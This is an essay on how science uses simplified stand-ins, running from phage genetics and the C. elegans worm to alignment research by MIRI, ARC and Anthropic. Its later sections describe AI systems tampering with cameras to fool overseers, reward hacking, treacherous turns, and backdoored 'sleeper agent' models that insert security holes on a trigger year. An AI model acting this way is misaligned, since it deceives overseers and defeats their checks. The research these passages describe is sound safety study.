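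Robert Robbins gives an example in his introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück, with 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, divided into eight groups of eight. The mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group. If you mix the bacteria first, the groups might contain 3, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 resistant ones, which gives a variance of 1.25. If you keep relatives together, they might contain 0, 8, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is the same, but the variance is 7.75.

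Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so it was very unlikely to contain a resistant one at the start. To check his counting method, he took ten samples from a single culture. The mean number of resistant bacteria was 16.7 and the variance was 15, as expected from chance alone. He then sampled 20 separate cultures. Eleven samples had no resistant bacteria, while one had 64 and another 107. The mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694.

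The method also gave a mutation rate. In another experiment, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. If mutations happen at random, with an average of $m$ per culture, then a fraction $e^{-m}$ of the cultures should have none. Setting $e^{-m} = 29/87$ gives $m \approx 1.1$. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so there was roughly one mutation for every 220 million.

The fit was imperfect because the cultures varied even more than the theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved the point only for the case they had studied, and left open whether it was the general rule. Their caution proved justified in 2007, when Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed that some bacteria can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA and pass on the resulting immunity to their descendants.

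The next question was what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group had reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another strain. Many biologists suspected that some protein in the sample was responsible, because proteins have more kinds of building blocks than DNA and so seemed better able to carry varied information. Phages made it easier to test whether genes were made of protein or DNA, because phages consist almost entirely of those two substances.

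Protein contains sulphur but no phosphorus, and DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur. Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, therefore labelled some phages with radioactive sulphur and others with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages infect bacteria and used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever was stuck to the outside. This removed 75% of the sulphur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and the bacteria could still produce new phages. The new phages contained less than 1% of the original sulphur label but at least 30% of the phosphorus, so mostly DNA had entered the cells and been passed on.

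Hershey and Chase concluded only that the DNA has "some function" in phage growth. Hernandez points out in *The Hershey-Chase Experiments (1952), by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase* that a little protein seems to have got into the cells, and that the experiment had more protein contamination than Avery's. Biologists still accepted its result faster than Avery's. One historian thinks this was because Hershey wrote directly to sceptical colleagues, while another thinks biologists were readier for the idea by 1952. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953.

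These answers carried over to people because human cells also store their genes in DNA and copy it in basically the same way. Delbrück could not have known that in 1937. Biologists established it later by studying other organisms.

The same strategy was less successful when biologists asked how cells switch genes on and off. François Jacob and Jacques Monod found a mechanism for this in bacteria, and Monod joked that what is true of the bacterium *E. coli* is true of the elephant. But according to Burian, the genetic material of animals and plants is structured so differently that bacteria are poor models of gene regulation in these organisms.

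### The worm with 302 neurons

By 1963, Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist in Cambridge, thought that other people would soon finish the main work on the gene. In June he wrote to Max Perutz, the head of his laboratory, that he wanted to move on to how animals develop and how nervous systems work. Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces the letter. Brenner wrote that the great difficulty was that "the nature of the problem has not yet been clearly defined", so nobody knew what experiments to do. He credited the success of molecular biology partly to phages, which copy and use their genes much as higher organisms do but are far easier to work with. He wanted an animal that would make development easier to study in the same way.

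In October he proposed a small roundworm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, which he later replaced with its relative *C. elegans*. He had chosen it for these features:

| Feature of the worm | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| It matures in three and a half days and lays up to 200 eggs | Following many generations quickly |
| It is about 1 mm long and eats bacteria | Keeping huge numbers in a laboratory, as with microbes |
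| Most worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, and about 0.1% are males | Keeping a mutant line going from a single worm, and still crossing two lines when needed |
| It has only about a thousand cells | Identifying every cell and tracing its ancestry |
| It has skin, gut, muscle and nerve cells | Studying how one egg produces different tissues |

By 1983 John Sulston and others had traced the ancestry of every cell in the worm C. elegans. They found that 131 of the 1,090 body cells that form in a hermaphrodite always die, and Robert Horvitz found genes that control these deaths. In 1992 David Vaux and colleagues put BCL2, a human gene that keeps cells alive, into worms, and it prevented some of the deaths. This was unusually direct evidence that a finding in worms applies to people. Ankeny (2001) argues that the later experiments depended on years of purely descriptive work like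 Sulston's.

Ankeny also notes that biologists first chose the worm to study the nervous system. Progress there was slower. In 1986 John White, Brenner and others published a wiring diagram of all 302 neurons, pieced together from electron-microscope images of thin slices. The diagram let researchers identify circuits. Even before it was published, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring data and a laser that could kill single cells to find the neurons that make a worm back away from a touch on the head.

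Forty years later, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the diagram. According to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, the anatomy alone is not enough to understand the worm's mechanisms. One reason is that the diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not whether a signal excites the next neuron or quiets it. Because of this, *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* could interpret only 40% of the connection patterns among three neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* points out that researchers also lack basic electrical measurements, such as how fast a neuron responds, for large parts of the nervous system.

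Neurons also influence each other through chemicals that spread outside the connections in the diagram. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured neurons' effects on each other directly by switching on neurons one at a time with light and recording how the others responded. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares the resulting map of 188 neurons in the head with a simulation based on the wiring. The map and the simulation divide the neurons into noticeably different groups, but the comparison is rough because they cover different sets of neurons.

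Whole-worm simulations are still limited. A 2024 model from Beijing includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, the blogger ccli (2025) complains that the model can only zigzag forward and does not learn. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* sets a minimum of 95% of the neurons for a whole-brain emulation. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, neuroscientists propose combining the wiring with gene-expression data and recordings in what they call "a first actual attempt" at a bottom-up model.

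Neuroscientists also don't know how much it would help to have better wiring data. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) calls it an open question how much of a nervous system's function follows from its wiring. It suggests measuring this by simulating a fly's complete wiring without adjusting anything to fit the fly's behaviour, and recording where the simulation goes wrong.

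Brenner's criteria for choosing the worm C. elegans may partly explain why mapping the connections in its nervous system answered less than many had hoped. A tiny animal with few cells is ideal for genetics and for mapping, but its neurons are so small that it is hard to record from them with electrodes. Researchers chose the squid, by contrast, because it has axons large enough to record from easily.

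### Visual awareness as a model of consciousness

Francis Crick later took the same approach to consciousness. In 1990 he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed starting with visual awareness. They thought a precise definition of consciousness would be premature, so they didn't give one. Crick later challenged anyone who called this cheating to try defining a gene. They also set aside the subjective feel of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

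Francis Crick and Christof Koch chose to study consciousness through vision because visual experience is vivid and detailed, and because researchers can record from the similar visual system of monkeys. They assumed that all forms of consciousness depend on one basic mechanism, or perhaps a few. If so, an explanation of visual awareness would also explain much about the experience of pain or smell.

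Researchers could then look for the *neural correlate of consciousness*, the smallest set of brain events that is enough for a particular experience. One method is to show each eye a different picture. People then see the two pictures alternate every few seconds, although neither picture changes. In 1997 David Sheinberg and Nikos Logothetis reported results from monkeys trained to signal which picture they saw. In the higher visual areas, about 90% of the neurons that responded to the pictures changed their activity with what the monkey reported seeing. Earlier experiments had found far fewer such neurons in the areas that first receive signals from the eyes.

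Crick and Koch first suggested that groups of neurons produce awareness by firing in step about 40 times a second, but by 2003 they no longer thought this was enough.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that this kind of research does not address the central question. He called it an "easy problem" to explain how the brain tells objects apart, combines information or reports what it perceives, however long the explanation takes. The *hard problem* is why any of this comes with experience. Even if neurons that fire in sync combine an object's colour and shape, one can still ask why seeing the object feels like something.

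One answer is that people used to say the same about life, until biochemists explained it. Chalmers had anticipated this comparison and argued that the two cases differ. Sceptics about life doubted that chemistry could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, so nothing remained to explain once biochemists showed how it does. He argued that explaining every function of consciousness would still leave out the experience.

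Crick and Koch replied that the best approach for the moment was to find the neural correlate of consciousness. In 2003 they wrote that attacking the hard problem head-on seemed fruitless, and that they hoped a causal explanation of the neural correlate would make the problem clearer. That hope is a reason to pursue their programme, but it doesn't settle whether Chalmers is right. Koch was confident enough about the easier part, finding the correlate, that in 1998 he bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear one within 25 years. He conceded in 2023.

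By then there were many theories of consciousness, and most experiments came from supporters of the theory they tested. In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium published a large one in *Nature* in 2025, testing two theories. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex at the front. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with how the parts of a system affect each other as a whole, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

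The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. It measured their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head, or electrodes that epilepsy patients already had in their brains. Participants had to press a button only for certain target pictures. They saw the others just as clearly without having to respond, so the researchers could partly separate activity related to seeing from activity related to the task.

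| Question | Global workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | The back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both areas showed the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex did not show which way it was facing |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and the second burst at the front was mostly missing |
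| Which areas synchronise? | The front and the back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and visual areas did to some extent, but there was no lasting synchrony within the back |

Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but others that its supporters had accepted beforehand failed. Neither camp gave up its theory. Some supporters of integrated information theory, for example, argued that the implanted electrodes covered too little of the back of the brain to detect the synchrony they expected. The experiment still left both sides with specific failures to explain.

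Even a clear win for one theory would not have answered Chalmers, because the predictions concerned where and when brain activity occurs. Researchers can check whether a result about vision also holds for sound or pain by repeating the experiment with those senses. They have no comparable check for the hard problem, because they do not agree on what a solution would look like. Delbrück did not have this difficulty, because once the phage experiments pointed to DNA as the genetic material, biologists knew how to test whether the same was true of other organisms.

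## Idealised and worst-case starting points in alignment theory

The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so some theorists study deliberately unrealistic versions of the problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made the problem easier by assuming unlimited computing power. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, made it harder by looking for a method that would work even if every unknown fact about AI turned out to be unfavourable.

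### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. He argued that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the last, so no arrangement of gears could play. He was right that a person was hiding in the machine, but wrong that gears could not play chess.

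Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure for playing perfectly. It lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and then works backward. For example, suppose White can play A, B or C, and the game ends after Black's reply. If one reply to A gives a draw and the others lose for Black, Black will choose the draw, so A is worth a draw. If some reply to B wins for Black, B loses. If every reply to C loses for Black, C wins, and White should play it. Repeating this from the last moves to the first gives the value of every position.

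No computer could work through every possible line of play in chess. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give $10^{120}$ lines. Shannon calculated that a machine checking a million lines per second would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. His practical version of the search looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for factors such as mobility. It still reasons backward, but from these estimated scores instead of from the ends of games.

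*Unbounded analysis*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, is named after this approach of asking how to solve a problem on an impossibly large computer. Dropping a condition in this way is one of Pólya's moves. Someone who can't write the program even for such a computer doesn't yet understand what the task involves, and faster hardware won't help. Even after someone can write it, a practical version may still take a long time. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, and programmers needed several new ideas along the way.

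Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, explained that MIRI's researchers looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to do if the challenge were much simpler. They kept the problems that they could work on mathematically, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI.

Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers know how to make such a computer maximise a score that comes out of an indestructible box. The computer treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that don't fit what it has observed, and acts on the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to simpler ones. It can do this without looking inside any hypothesis. But no box reports the amount of diamond in the universe. The computer would have to find the carbon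 atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares argued that nobody could write that program for a computer of any size.

### Logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists *logical uncertainty* among MIRI's research problems. A computer may have all the information needed to answer a question, such as whether a very distant digit of π is even, without having worked out the answer. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what is certain.

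In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. It works like a market with a share for every claim. Each share pays a dollar if its claim is true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. The traders are all the reasonably fast programs that could look for patterns in the prices. Garrabrant's algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing "this digit is even" at 90 cents for digit after digit, although only half of them turned out to be even, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares. The price therefore has to move toward 50 cents.

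The group solved a problem that had been vague. They proved from this one condition that the prices become consistent with each other in the long run, and that the prices often reflect a pattern among theorems well before anyone could prove the theorems one by one.

The algorithm did not give MIRI a usable program, because it is far too slow to run. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't establish how good the prices are on a given day. It also doesn't settle how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, which an AI might need to do when considering actions it can prove it won't take. The diamond problem remained too, since knowing how confident to be in a claim doesn't help a computer find the carbon atoms in its model. MIRI had the equivalent of Shannon's exhaustive chess search for one part of the problem, but no equivalent of his practical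 version.

### How idealising can go wrong

Researchers can also simplify away the problem they wanted to understand. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an AI that designs a successor and tries to verify that the successor will keep the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate the successor and see what it does. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, whereas the original problem was how to trust a successor at least as capable as itself. According to the same entry, one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The remedy is to make whatever was lost a new requirement, in this case that the AI must approve the successor without predicting its every action.

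Some readers of Soares's article doubted the approach. One of them, Jacob Cannell, argued that assuming unlimited computing power can direct attention to the wrong solutions, and that fields like machine learning advance through experimentally tested approximations. Soares replied that programmers had also once relied on ad hoc rules for handling uncertainty, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a general theory. Cannell answered that hand-built systems had stayed dominant in most fields for decades after Pearl, until neural networks replaced them.

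Since 2015, developers have trained models that write software and prove theorems without first solving MIRI's problems, which supports Cannell's view of how to build capable AI. This progress does less to answer Soares, whose concern was safety. Nobody can yet reliably find the part of a large model that represents diamonds, and Christiano ran into the same difficulty starting from worst-case assumptions.

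### Asking for a method that works in the worst case

Most proposals for aligning AI depend on facts that nobody knows, such as what very large neural networks will learn and how they will behave in new situations. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, proposed looking for a training method that works however those facts turn out. The method must never produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, which he called *egregious misalignment*. It must also be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall behind others.

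He would propose an algorithm and then try to tell a plausible story in which it fails. Even a single unlikely story was enough to rule the algorithm out, as long as it didn't contradict anything he knew about the world. He would then revise the algorithm or think of another, and repeat the process.

His first proposal was an AI that predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan, and chooses the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and it finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the faked video looks better than video of any real future would.

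Christiano then gave the raters AI assistants to point out consequences the raters had missed. This fails if the AI found its model of the world through an enormous search that no assistant can repeat or split into smaller tasks. The model might predict what happens off camera, including the tampering, but the assistants could not access those predictions.

So Christiano considered searching only for models of the world that a person can understand. In the next story, the AI describes the world as atoms. The simplest description that lets a person predict the video then lists the atoms, but not which of them make up a camera or a thief. Christiano realised this story was mistaken, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that contains it. But an AI could still use unfamiliar concepts without modelling individual atoms, so a more believable version of the problem remained.

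If every algorithm fails, he looks for what the failure stories have in common. The common features might show why alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count that explanation as a success too, and it would be informative in the same way as a barrier result in complexity theory.

Christiano gave several reasons for accepting such a strict standard. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can use extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to handle those as well. And an algorithm that meets the standard has a good chance of working on unforeseen future AI systems.

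He guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. Such a strategy would still not be proven safe. He expected some convincing arguments, some years of failed attempts to break the method, and then far more practical than theoretical work. He wrote that his optimism about feasibility came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions".

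The loop relies heavily on judgement about which stories are plausible. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments how to tell when a story is convincing enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise, "so I have a pretty low bar". A researcher who required a more convincing story could keep an algorithm that Christiano would throw away.

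### A diamond in a vault

In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the camera problem into a research problem of its own, *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's locks and other machinery, while people watch through a camera. The AI contains a network, the predictor, that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens, the video would look fine, although the predictor might well contain the information that the diamond was gone.

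The obvious step is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for cases they understand, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and nobody can supply the correct answers for those cases.

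Researchers could try to rule out the second reporter by favouring simpler ones. That fails if the predictor's concepts are so unfamiliar that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. In early 2022 ARC awarded $274,000 in prizes for proposals, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

ARC then set a more modest goal than a full translation. In ordinary cases, the predictor predicts that a diamond will be visible because there is one in the vault. If a researcher had an explanation of how that prediction arises, an algorithm could flag any case where the same prediction arose in some other way. People would then know to check the vault, even if they didn't understand what had produced the prediction. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

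A proof about a large neural network would be the ideal explanation, but researchers usually can't produce one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for something weaker, *heuristic arguments*, which give a reasonable estimate that later arguments can correct. ARC described this work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks work inside) with formal verification (proving that a program does what it should).

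Number theorists have long made such estimates. Near a large number $N$, about one number in $\ln N$ is prime. If $n$ and $n + 2$ were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one $n$ in $(\ln N)^2$. The estimate goes up once you notice that $n$ and $n + 2$ are always both even or both odd. This is close to the problem behind logical induction, which is how to make a sensible guess about a mathematical fact before working it out.

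### The Matching Sampling Principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had no way to tell when such an estimate was good enough. *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopted random sampling as the standard. Sampling is the usual way to estimate a program's average output. It runs the program on $N$ random inputs and averages the results, with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by $N$. According to the *Matching Sampling Principle*, there is always a *mechanistic* method that does at least as well in about the same time. Roughly, a mechanistic method deduces its estimate from the program's structure, without ever assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

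In symbols, let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$, in a context $c$ that is also random. The estimator $G$ receives the weights, the context, and an explanation $\pi$ of the network that is at most about as long as the weights. It may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

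The right-hand side is the error of sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The context prevents the explanation from simply being the answer, because one short explanation cannot contain the answers for every possible context.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of counting how many numbers up to $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three. Of the first 100 numbers, 49 have an even number of prime factors.

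Suppose you test 1,000 random numbers from a set of $2^{30}$, and 480 of them have an even number of prime factors. If you are sampling, you conclude that 48% of the whole set do, or about 515 million. A mechanistic estimator presumes that half of them do, which is 536,870,912, and that the result for one number gives no information about any other. The test found 20 fewer than expected, so the estimator subtracts 20 and makes no other change.

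If the presumption is sound, this is much more accurate. The true total should be within a few tens of thousands of half, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 17 million. Mathematicians have proved that the proportion approaches one half. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the total also stays nearly as close to half as it would with coin flips.

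If the presumption is wrong, the estimator can be far off. For square numbers, all 1,000 tests will come out even, because every prime factor of a square appears an even number of times. Sampling gives the right answer immediately, but the mechanistic estimator still puts the proportion near one half until it is given this reason in the explanation $\pi$. ARC conjectures that whenever a presumption fails badly, there is a reason short enough to write down.

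ARC wants an estimator this robust because a deceptive AI might behave well on every input that people test. It also wants to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Seeing it happen would take about $10^{18}$ random trials. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million trials in total, and multiply the results.

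### Results on random networks

ARC's main result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. For a single artificial neuron that outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the average output can be calculated without running the neuron on sample inputs. If the input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their algorithm tracks the averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the neurons, updating them layer by layer.

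For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, they proved that the best version needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling when the required error is small enough. The proof covers a simplified class of neurons, but experiments on more standard ones gave similar results. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The algorithms do worse as networks get deeper. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The base case covers only untrained networks, which can't deceive anyone. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, and he expects that to be much harder.

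ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks like $1/N$, so its total over all sample sizes is infinite, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this holds for several problems but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The counterexample does not refute the Matching Sampling Principle, which requires mechanistic estimators only to match sampling. That principle would also be harder to refute, since ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

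### What ARC can hand to outsiders, and what it lacks

Each proposed solution to the vault problem needed a person to look for a failure story. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. An estimator for random networks is easy to judge, because researchers can compare its error with that of sampling. The work is also easy to divide. Winer suggests that one academic could work on transformers, the networks behind language models, while another takes a problem from physics that they already understand.

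In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest on random networks with the competition platform AIcrowd, offering $100,000 in prizes and encouraging entrants to use language models. One reason, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, is that progress on some core problems now seems possible by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which AI is getting better at. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep for the final phase, which closed on 17 October.

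The contest covers only part of the first ingredient in ARC's plan. Winer, who writes for himself rather than for all of ARC, is frank about the other ingredients.

| What the plan needs | Where it stood in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Working for random networks and some other random structures |
| A way to notice structure as training adds it, and to turn it into advice for the estimator | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
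| A way to handle real inputs, such as users' requests to a chatbot | A set of bounded technical questions that ARC has hardly begun to study |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for | "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda" |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | No well-defined conjecture, and mostly on hold |

In the search for structure, Winer wants good toy examples on simple models of computation, and he writes that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

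Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could reveal more from its code than from running it. If a trained network's workings were that well hidden in its weights, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. If that takes as much computation as the training, it doubles the total, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

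ARC first sought explanations so that it could use anomaly detection to tell a real diamond from a photograph of one, but it now treats anomaly detection as optional. Each problem ARC moved to was clearer than the last, but several unsolved steps remain between the clearest one and the original problem of the diamond in the vault.

### Is the worst case too much to ask?

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, because any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. He answered that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or explain why they can't. But those fields mostly work on precise problems, and he admitted that "plausible story" is not precise. His best precedent is early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually defined security exactly.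 He still named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns.

The demand may also be unnecessary, because real networks are unlikely to simulate atoms or reason by pure logical deduction the way the networks in Christiano's stories do. He replied that powerful models will probably take some similar steps, and that he doubted a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking would work on complicated ones. This is a good reason to test methods on simple cases, but it doesn't show that networks trained by ordinary methods will be dangerous.

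Christiano did not claim that they would. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theorists and experimenters to work at the same time. He also told a more pessimistic critic that "winging it" might well work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely. Worst-case research is most valuable if winging it doesn't work for that long.

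## Measurable stand-ins in alignment experiments

Experimenters, unlike theorists, need something they can run and measure, so they have looked for stand-ins among existing AI systems. The most convenient stand-ins produce a score, so researchers can tell whether a new method beats the last one.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that this encouraged imprecise speculation. It instead described the risk in terms of ordinary machine learning and listed five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

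| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way through the room |
| Reward hacking | It gets points for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
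| Distributional shift | It learned to clean in an office, and the same habits are dangerous in a factory |

They listed only problems that researchers could start experimenting on right away and that mattered for the most advanced systems of the time. They expected these problems to become more serious as developers let AI systems act in more complicated surroundings with less supervision.

Even keeping the robot from breaking the vase is harder than it looks. An engineer could subtract points for every change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop people from moving things. She could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box. She could also penalise the robot for gaining influence, measured by how many outcomes it can choose between, but then a button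 that cuts the power to a million homes would count as very little influence because it has only two settings.

Researchers turned some of the five problems into small simulated tests. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one, from the AI Safety Gridworlds collection, in which an agent has to get from one place to another without making a change it cannot undo. In 2019 OpenAI released a set of simulated robots for measuring safe exploration.

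When researchers moved on to language models, reward hacking and scalable oversight became more pressing, because models could cheat on the tests that scored their code and wrote long answers that human raters could not fully check. Later lists divided the field differently. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues named four unsolved problems in 2022: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the wider systems around a model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original five problems with real uses of AI and looked for what the technical definitions had left out.

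Nobody has fully solved any of the five problems, but they became research topics. Reward hacking was one of ten failures that AI agents at Anthropic worked on in 2026. Weak-to-strong supervision is a way to measure progress on scalable oversight.

### Planting a flaw in order to study it

The 2016 list was about accidents. Many alignment researchers worry more about a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different aim once it is in use. Such a model would pass its tests, so researchers might have one and not know it.

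In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic proposed deliberately making models with particular flaws. Alignment researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the species that biologists use as stand-ins.

At the time, researchers had almost no experimental evidence about whether AI systems would deceive the people training them, and they relied largely on philosophical arguments to choose what to work on. With a model organism, they could study what makes a flaw more likely and test methods for detecting or removing it on a model whose flaw they already knew. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for using planted flaws, which is that researchers often don't know the truth about flaws that arise naturally. The Anthropic researchers also hoped that convincing examples would help companies and governments agree on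 costly precautions if the danger turned out to be real.

One suggested experiment tests for a *treacherous turn*, in which a model behaves well until it is deployed. The researcher instructs a model to tell users that the AI hates them, then trains it to be helpful and harmless. Each conversation includes a label marking it as training or deployment. After training, the researcher changes the label to deployment and checks whether the hostile message returns.

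The proposal recommended making a treacherous turn easy for the model at first, then gradually giving the model less help. The easiest version can show only that a model is capable of a treacherous turn. In the hardest version, the training is meant to prevent the behaviour, so its appearance would be evidence that it could happen by accident.

The best-known example is "Sleeper Agents," which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The experiment shows that a hidden flaw can survive safety training, but because the researchers planted the flaw, it doesn't show how often such flaws arise on their own.

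*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for finding flaws in language models by trying the methods on flaws planted deliberately. The team trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as always flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, again using two methods. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models.

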